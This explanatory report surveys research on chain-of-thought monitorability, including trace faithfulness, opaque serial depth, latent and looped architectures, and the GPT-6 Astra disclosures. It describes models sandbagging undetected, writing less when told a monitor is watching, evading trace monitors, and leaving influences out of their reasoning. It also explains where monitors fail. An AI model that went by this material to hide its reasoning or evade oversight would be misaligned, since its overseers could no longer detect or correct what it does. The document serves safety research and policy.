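In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI concludes that training at the current scale does not seriously damage monitorability, but warns that much larger runs could. An earlier Anthropic study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, also found that rewarding correct answers made traces more faithful at first, but that improvement soon levelled off.

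In an OpenAI evaluation of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, monitorability originally appeared to collapse late in training. Guan and colleagues later traced this to a statistical error. The researchers had compared 30 answers with and without a prompt that encouraged sandbagging, and kept every problem on which the prompt seemed to have an effect. Even if a prompt has no effect, chance will make it seem to have one on nearly half of the problems. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging late in training, so the monitor lost points for failing to detect sandbagging that hadn't happened.

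The corrected method uses one part of the answers to select problems and the rest to calculate the score. From about step 600 of training, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified, so too little sandbagging remained for a reliable score.

Other training can seriously harm monitorability. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with rewards that conflicted with their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured longer answers. The models learned to exceed the limit every time, though their traces were still mostly about how to stay within it. Across three tasks, the monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that broke the instructions in this way.

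This doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, which came from ordinary training runs, not from rewards built to conflict with the prompt. It is also weak evidence about harms that need planning, since a model can write too many words without planning to. But no developer can guarantee that every reward in a large training run matches the instructions in the prompt. When Yan and Hewitt added to the training prompts a description of what the reward actually favoured, monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. Another language model wrote the descriptions from examples of rewarded behaviour, so the researchers didn't need to know the flaw in advance.

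Korbak and colleagues also warned that training on outputs could affect traces indirectly, because the same weights produce both. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* confirms that training can make the trace less informative even when only the final output is graded.

### Four levels of necessity

Bürger and colleagues question whether a necessary trace is therefore a monitorable one. A model might need its trace for one part of a task while what the monitor is looking for affects the answer in some other way. They therefore distinguish four increasingly strict levels, which they illustrate with a model that diagnoses patients and a monitor that has to find out whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

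| Level | What the model needs the trace for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is easy enough to diagnose without a trace |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values in writing, but can take age into account in a single pass afterwards |
| 2 | Processing age as well | Age subtly affects the written reasoning, and the model can't add its influence separately |
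| 3.m | At least *m* forward passes in a row that deal mainly with age | The model has to reason about the patient's age at some length |

The same distinctions apply to a model that cheats on a programming task. At Level 1, the model may need a trace to work out that the task is too hard, but then choose a simple way to cheat without further reasoning. At Level 3.m, the cheating itself takes so much planning that the model must devote many consecutive passes to it. The argument for monitoring grave harms is about this last case.

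### Measuring what a trace leaves out

To find out whether traces omit important influences, Bürger and colleagues first had to estimate how often an influence was present. They ran a model many times on the same patient record, with and without one attribute, such as the patient's sex. Let $p_{11}$ be the rate of correct diagnoses with the attribute and $p_{01}$ the rate without it, with a written trace in both cases. The minimum share of correct diagnoses that the attribute influenced is then

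$$R = \frac{\max(0,\; p_{11} - p_{01})}{p_{11}}$$

Suppose the model's diagnosis is correct in 600 of 1,000 runs with the attribute and in 450 of 1,000 without it. Then $p_{11}$ is 0.60, $p_{01}$ is 0.45, and *R* is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. Other evidence or luck can account for at most 450 of the 600 correct diagnoses, so the attribute must have helped in at least 150 of them.

The true number could be higher. If the model relied on the attribute every time it was available, the attribute influenced all 600, including the 450 the model could have got right without it. The formula can't show whether this happened or which runs the attribute affected.

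The monitorability score compares *R* with $\pi_Z$, the share of correct traces that show the attribute influencing the reasoning:

$$M = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi_Z}{R}\right)$$

If 2% of the correct traces in the example mention the influence, *M* is 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08. Only 12 traces mention an influence that was present in at least 150. A score of 1 would mean that at least 150 traces mention it.

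To ensure the trace was necessary, the researchers counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without one. They also required the attribute to change the success rate by more than eight percentage points, because a smaller effect might change the outcome in only a few borderline cases.

### The diagnosis experiment

The clearest failures came from thyroid cases in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose among ten diagnoses using 22 attributes. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never showed either influence, so both scores were close to zero.

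The percentages are averages over only the cases that passed the researchers' filters, so they don't mean that sex affected a fifth of all the model's diagnoses. A trace didn't count as showing the influence if it only repeated the patient's sex while summarizing the record. Another language model judged whether each trace used the attribute, and it agreed with human labels about 95% of the time on the thyroid cases.

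In a second medical dataset, the traces often didn't show the influence of sex and age. On ordinary multiple-choice questions with hints, two of the smaller models sometimes gave the hinted answer only when they wrote a trace, and even then the trace didn't always show the hint's influence. An answer the model already had before writing can't explain these failures.

These results put the failures at Level 1 or higher. The model might still have needed its trace only for other parts of the diagnosis, and taken the patient's sex into account at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took traces that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found where it had settled on an answer. They then added the patient's sex to the record and asked for the diagnosis, without changing the trace or its cached keys and values.

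This should have had nearly the full effect if the model took sex into account only when it gave its answer. It had about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have entered while the model was writing, which makes these failures Level 2. The experiment doesn't show whether the influence passed through the model's choice of words or the cached vectors behind them, because the researchers froze both.

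The result weakens the claim that the written tokens include the relevant part of the reasoning. It doesn't affect the claims about long reasoning, since the model did need its trace. The traces were readable accounts of a diagnosis, but they left out something that had affected it.

The explanation may be innocent, since normal ranges for laboratory values can differ between men and women and the model may have used the right range without saying why. Alternatively, the patient's sex may have slightly biased many steps, or the model may have reasoned about it internally. Bürger and colleagues can't tell which of these happened. Their score also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a model that listed every attribute as important would get a perfect score. They tested only harmless tasks and models with up to 31 billion parameters.

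Bürger and colleagues still expect traces to become monitorable at Level 3.m when *m* is large enough. They think it very likely that Emmons's experiments were at this level, which would explain why monitoring worked so well there. This is encouraging for detecting planned sabotage, but less so for detecting a bias that influences a long decision without ever becoming an explicit topic, such as prejudice in hiring. They haven't tested this, and nobody knows how large *m* would have to be. They also assume that developers haven't trained the traces directly, that the reasoning is legible, and that models have little control over what they write in their traces.

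### How well models can shape their traces on request

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can control their reasoning traces with a benchmark called CoT-Control, which combines more than 13,000 ordinary test problems with instructions about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase letters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Models followed instructions about their final answers much more reliably.

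OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that 13 reasoning models followed instructions about their chains of thought between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The models often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so they had evidently understood it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their traces raised the rates slightly.

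Larger models had somewhat more control over their traces, but control declined with longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning. In one small open model, it fell more than tenfold during training. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, OpenAI's system card lists a success rate of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking on traces of 10,000 characters, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Newer Claude models have less control than older ones. One of the benchmark's authors hypothesized in an online discussion that Anthropic may have trained the traces of some earlier models directly.

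Following a user's arbitrary instruction differs from hiding a plan. A model with a goal of its own might have a stronger reason to control its trace, and it might need to control something other than capital letters. OpenAI concedes that the benchmark could overestimate or underestimate the relevant ability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship varied with the instruction and the evaluation. A low score on CoT-Control therefore can't replace a direct test of monitorability.

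Poor control also doesn't prevent unintended omissions. Nothing in the thyroid experiment suggests that Qwen3-8B was trying to conceal the patient's sex, but a monitor reading its traces would still have missed the influence.

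## Reasoning that is not written down: recurrent and latent models

The case for monitoring depends on the assumption that a long chain of reasoning has to pass through text. As Korbak and colleagues argue, this holds for standard transformers, where a written token is the only way to bring a result from a high layer back to a low one. Other designs let a model take many more steps in a row without writing anything. In September 2026, a report that OpenAI had used one of these designs in GPT-6 Astra started a dispute about how much unwritten reasoning a model should be able to do.

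### Counting the steps between readable points

The number of layers is only a rough guide to how long a model can reason without writing, because some layers do more than others. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary operations instead. They treat the network as a circuit whose wires carry numbers rather than bits. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by addition or multiplication, or applies a simple function to one number.

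They then mark the points that people can read, such as the prompt and every written token. The opaque serial depth is the longest chain of operations between readable points, in the shallowest circuit that does the job:

$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_{u}\; \min_{C_u}\; \bigl(\text{longest path in } C_u\bigr)$$

Here *u* runs over the readable points, and $C_u$ is any circuit that computes *u* from the readable points before it. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without this limit, a lookup table with an answer for every possible input would count as a very shallow circuit.

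Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because the circuit first adds them in pairs and then adds the two sums.

| Layer | Multiplying | Adding | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
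| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion weights, the same method gives a depth of at most

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

where *T* is the number of tokens. At the model's full length of 131,072 tokens, log₂ *T* is 17 and the bound is 11,662. At 1,024 tokens it is 11,522, so a text 128 times as long adds only about 1% to the depth.

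A depth of 11,662 counts successive additions and multiplications of numbers inside vectors, and one recognizable step of reasoning, such as working out 38 × 7, may take thousands of them. The figure is an upper bound on the minimum depth, since finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually intractable. It limits how much serial work the model could do before it writes a word, but the model may use much less of its depth.

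Calculating the bound by hand takes hours. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates it in seconds from a network's code, even before the network is trained. For the Gemma 3 models, the program's bounds were 27% to 29% higher than those calculated by hand.

### How depth grows in other designs

The same measure applies to very different networks. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens, *D* the length of the vectors and *K* the number of unwritten thoughts. The last column gives a rough count for 32 layers and 1,000 tokens or thoughts, ignoring the logarithms.

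| Design | Depth grows at most like | Rough count |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | 32 |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | 1,032 |
| Latent chain of thought | *L* · *K* (log *T* + log *D*) | 32,000 |
| Unreadable memory that lasts between queries | no limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* | no limit |

A recurrent network passes a vector from each token to the next within the same layer. A chain of dependent steps can therefore run along the whole text without using more layers, whereas a transformer needs another layer each time the chain moves to a later token. The depth of a recurrent network's computation can grow in proportion to the number of tokens, *T*, but in some networks it grows more slowly. If the network only adds up numbers, a circuit can add them in pairs, so the depth grows with log *T*.

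The best-known example of latent chain of thought is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. When a standard model has worked out that 38 × 20 is 760, it chooses the token "760", and that token enters the bottom layer. Coconut instead takes the final vector from the top of the network and feeds it in at the bottom as the next input, without choosing a token.

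Ten of Coconut's vector thoughts allow as many sequential steps as ten written tokens, but the model produces no readable text before the answer. Each vector can also carry far more information than a token, so Coconut avoids the limit on how much each step of written notes can hold.

If a model has lasting memory that people can't read, its chain of unwritten reasoning can continue after a conversation ends. The model could read a stored vector, process it, and store the result. It might then do the same on the next query, so a single entry could result from sequential computation built up over thousands of queries.

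Although vectors carry much more than words, the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that developers can't yet train models to reason well in vectors alone. Pretraining on human text shows a model what reasoning in words looks like, including false starts and corrections, but there is no comparable supply of examples in vectors.

### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth is a more modest change. In Astral Codex Ten's example, data pass through a four-layer network in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. Repeating layers 2 and 3 lets the network perform eight layers of computation. People also call such a network a looped transformer.

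Looping a layer adds depth to a model without adding weights. One layer run eight times takes less storage than eight separate layers, but the repeated passes can only reapply the knowledge already in that layer's weights. Each pass also uses computation that could have gone toward generating more tokens.

After the last loop, the model still has to choose a token, and only that token is fed back into the first layer. A 32-layer model that runs all its layers three times has an effective depth of 96 layers for each token, however many tokens it writes. In Coconut, by contrast, the depth of computation that can't be read as text increases with every latent thought.

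The number of loops can also grow with the length of the input, and in theory even slow growth matters. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can track objects through *n* rearrangements if it repeats its layers about log *n* times. With enough blank tokens to work on, it can also determine whether a path connects two points in a network. If the usual conjectures in complexity theory hold, no transformer of fixed depth can do either for inputs of every length.

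In the cups example, each repetition can do one round of merging, so 20 repetitions cover a million moves. The written solution needs at least a million tokens for the same number of moves. Finding paths works similarly. Once the network has computed which points lie within two links of each other, the next repetition can work out which lie within four, and the one after that within eight. After ten rounds, it has covered paths of 1,024 links.

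A looped model may still need a trace on some hard problems. The doubling trick works only when the network can process parts of the problem separately and merge the results. Theorists believe that many problems, such as computing the output of any given circuit, don't allow this. A model that always loops three times also has a fixed depth, so the TC0 limit on a single pass still applies to it.

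### DiffusionGemma: what counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that their measure depends on a judgement about which points people can read, and that no precise definition of readability exists. That judgement greatly affects the measure for DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind.

DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model, starts with a block of random tokens, called the canvas, and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps instead of writing from left to right. Each step passes on the current tokens and, for every position, a vector that blends the candidates for that position. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "Lyon" 40%, the vector is 0.6 times the vector for "Paris" plus 0.4 times the one for "Lyon". The next step therefore still has information about "Lyon", which would be lost if the model passed on only the token "Paris".

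In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth under both assumptions and compared it with that of the Gemma 4 model it is based on. They used a text length of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read what passes between steps | 23,571 | 1.1 |
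| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The largest figure assumes all 48 steps. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which makes the depth about a third as large.

To find out which assumption is closer to the truth, Engels and colleagues kept only the eight most probable tokens in the vector at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%, and flattened the rest. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so it didn't need anything in the vectors beyond a short list of candidate tokens and their probabilities.

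The words in a list could still form a code that people can't read, so the researchers examined the candidates in the model's responses to 800 real user prompts. Candidates above the 3% threshold were mostly the word that finally appeared at that position, a similar word, or one that ended up nearby. The lists of eight contained many unrelated words, but often only because the model had already given the first word a high probability and the other seven were arbitrary. DiffusionGemma was also about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4.

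This is good evidence that people can partly decode latent reasoning, at least in DiffusionGemma. Brauer and colleagues, in their work on dots, also read the intermediate values of an equation from the vectors above meaningless tokens. But DiffusionGemma is a favourable case because it builds each vector out of word vectors, while nothing keeps a Coconut-style thought close to the vocabulary. Engels and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to latent models with a different design, or to models trained heavily on final outcomes alone.

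A person could read all the intermediate drafts and still not know how the model got from one to the next, because every word can change at every step and later words can influence earlier ones.

Small differences between these bounds may not be informative. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. Their program gave a bound of 4,096 for one such model, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, although the first figure was for a text of only 512 tokens. In the Gemma 4 family, the order is reversed. The 26B mixture-of-experts model has a bound of 21,235, and the ordinary 31B model has one of 13,750. Since both numbers are upper bounds from an automatic calculation, this ratio of about 1.5 may come partly from how loose each bound is. A ratio as large as 28 is still informative.

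### What is known about GPT-6 Astra's design

On September 1, 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the reaction. Ryan Greenblatt, who had measured the effect of filler tokens, said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

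AI safety researchers already had a word, "neuralese", for reasoning in vectors that people can't read, and the 2025 forecast *AI 2027* had described it as a step towards AI systems that escape human monitoring.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring and that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny the press report that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to his statement. Three months later, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

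Astral Codex Ten sets out the best defence of OpenAI. It argues that monitoring depends on how many layers a model can use before it has to write, and that looping is just one way to add layers. Suppose that GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra has 180 after looping (both numbers are guesses). Another company could have built a model with 180 separate layers without anyone objecting. On this view, a plan that takes 1,000 layers of processing would still have to appear in Astra's trace several times.

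The argument is sound but limited, and it makes the comparison with neuralese look exaggerated. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert "a factor of two" into a number of layers. The comparison with GPT-4 also skips the models in between. If Astra's immediate predecessor was shallower than GPT-4, the latest increase could be more than twofold. A model trained on far more data may also do more reasoning with the same number of layers, which a ratio of depths doesn't measure.

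Some critics object more to the precedent than to the amount. Hashim reports that they see any deliberate step away from readable reasoning as crossing a line, because it invites competitors to take the next step. Pachocki seems to share part of this worry. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that he has warned against a race into unmonitorability. He also co-wrote the position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which recommends that developers evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. Under the EU's code of practice, Constantin adds, this information goes in a report to the EU's AI Office.

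### What OpenAI found when it tested Astra

The evidence about Astra's behaviour is firmer than the evidence about its design because it comes from the system card, OpenAI's published overview of the model's safety tests. OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than its earlier models, partly because it writes less and so gives a monitor less to read.

Astra is also much better at following instructions about its own trace. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports the results for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

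| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Only six months earlier, OpenAI had presented its models' poor control over their traces as good news for safety.

When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its trace, the model sometimes wrote much less. Some of its successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no reasoning tokens, only commands to its tools. Astra was even harder to monitor when instructed to evade the monitor, and it could then also do badly on a test on purpose without being caught. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it would probably be unable to detect covert sandbagging reliably.

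Other results were more reassuring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor OpenAI uses in practice checks the model's actions as well as its trace, and was much harder to evade than one that checks only the trace. When OpenAI asked Astra to solve a hidden maths problem while working on something else, it could do so, but a monitor told to look for irrelevant mathematics found the reasoning every time.

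OpenAI concludes that Astra can't yet hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside innocent-looking text, so the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to harmful tasks that require no reasoning trace. The claim that Astra can't hide its reasoning is well supported, at least for mathematics. But the conclusion about risk overlooks what Bürger and colleagues call Level 1. An agent might need a long, innocent trace to understand a program, then choose in a single pass which line to damage.

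The UK AI Security Institute also tested the longest maths problems Astra can solve without a reasoning trace and found it far ahead of earlier GPT models. The institute cautioned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. It had little time for the evaluation and could not complete its tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent.

None of this shows that loops caused the decline. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 position paper, was working at OpenAI at the time and attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in the architecture or to training on the traces. Outsiders can't check this without a version of Astra trained the same way but without loops. If he is right, the outlook for monitoring is worse, because a company can stop looping layers but is unlikely to stop making its models more intelligent. Pachocki wrote in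 *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is progressively diminishing.

### OpenAI's study of November 2026

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026) examines how well models reason without a written trace and how well they control what they write in one. Both abilities should make a model harder to monitor. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

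OpenAI found that better pretraining and some changes to the architecture improve reasoning without a written trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the trace. The finding about architecture qualifies Korbak's explanation from September, although it doesn't show how much Astra's design contributed.

The result for reinforcement learning seems to conflict with OpenAI's March study, in which models' control over their traces declined as training went on, but the two may be compatible because the new study's claim is only that such training *can* increase control. Still, the March result is no longer a good reason to hope that more reinforcement learning will keep traces faithful by itself.

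OpenAI measures the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen:

$$\log \text{perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives values for several models, measured on the company's own code. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, these values correspond to the following typical probabilities for the correct token.

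| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model behind OpenAI's recent results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next major new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

A plausible reason why lower perplexity should go with better unwritten reasoning is that, during pretraining, a model has to predict each token in a single pass. If a document contains "38 × 27 =" followed by 1,026, with no working, the model can predict the answer well only by calculating it internally. Perplexity is therefore partly a test of reasoning without written steps. Pachocki makes the related point that chain of thought makes models far more capable but does not lower their perplexity.

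draganover collects evidence that the two measures are strongly correlated across models and argues that looping can raise unwritten reasoning further. A correlation of this kind can't separate the effect of perplexity from everything else that changes between one model and the next. Still, it fits OpenAI's study, and it suggests that monitoring will get harder even if every company keeps to standard transformers. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not go beyond them until, for example, they have a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

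OpenAI calls both of its measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without a trace may write one anyway, as models did in METR's test with clues. A model may also be able to control its trace but never use that ability to hide anything. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control were no better at evading monitors in some tests. OpenAI still concludes that the two trends together indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

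Tests of OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, gave some support to this forecast. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the model's system card, quotes OpenAI's finding that it evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

### When the task matters more than the writing

Some evidence suggests that how easily a model can be monitored depends less on whether it writes its reasoning down than on what the task requires. DiffusionGemma is about as monitorable as an ordinary Gemma model, although it passes vectors between its steps. Qwen3-8B, a standard transformer, writes long, readable traces, yet these almost never showed how a patient's sex had influenced its diagnosis. Astra was easy to catch when its hidden task needed written mathematics, but hard to catch when it only had to give wrong answers on purpose.

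These comparisons usefully correct the idea that written reasoning is transparent and latent reasoning is not. Architecture still matters, because it affects which tasks a model can solve only by writing out its reasoning. Astra could not hide its work on the maths problem because it could not solve the problem without writing. A model with a thousand Coconut-style thoughts per answer might have solved it in its vectors, leaving no written reasoning for the monitor to check.

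### Should developers report this depth?

On September 10, 2026, nine days after the first report about Astra, the AI safety organization Redwood Research asked AI companies to regularly disclose the opaque serial depth of their models, in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes prototypes that a company uses only internally, since it is easier to stop work on an unreadable design at that stage.

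A company could do this without publishing its architecture. Redwood suggests giving the depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated the same way for both. Pachocki's statement about GPT-4 had this form, except that GPT-4's design is secret. Outside evaluators would verify the figure, perhaps without seeing the design. Interviews with employees could be enough, as long as staff can report false statements to the evaluators.

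Redwood's second proposed measure compares a model's ability without a trace to its overall ability. Both would be scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. For example, past models might have gained three points without a trace when they gained three points overall. If a new training method adds three points overall but eight without a trace, it has shifted reasoning out of the written trace. The company would first train the model on similar tasks without a trace, so that the test doesn't underestimate its ability.

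The second measure, a model's score without a trace, would register improvements that depth misses. Depth depends only on the architecture, so it stays the same when better training enables a model to do more within the same layers, and OpenAI's study suggests that this is a large part of the problem. But the score can only be measured once a model exists, whereas depth can be calculated from a design before anyone trains it.

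Redwood doesn't treat either number as a substitute for testing monitors directly. In its stress tests, a model would get an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and try to complete both without being caught. The testers would first simply tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to evade the monitor, in case it had been holding back.

The proposal also covers groups of AI agents that work together. They could exchange vectors instead of messages, for example by sharing parts of their key-value caches. Redwood warns that this might hide a lot of communication while adding little to the measured depth, so it asks companies to disclose such links separately.
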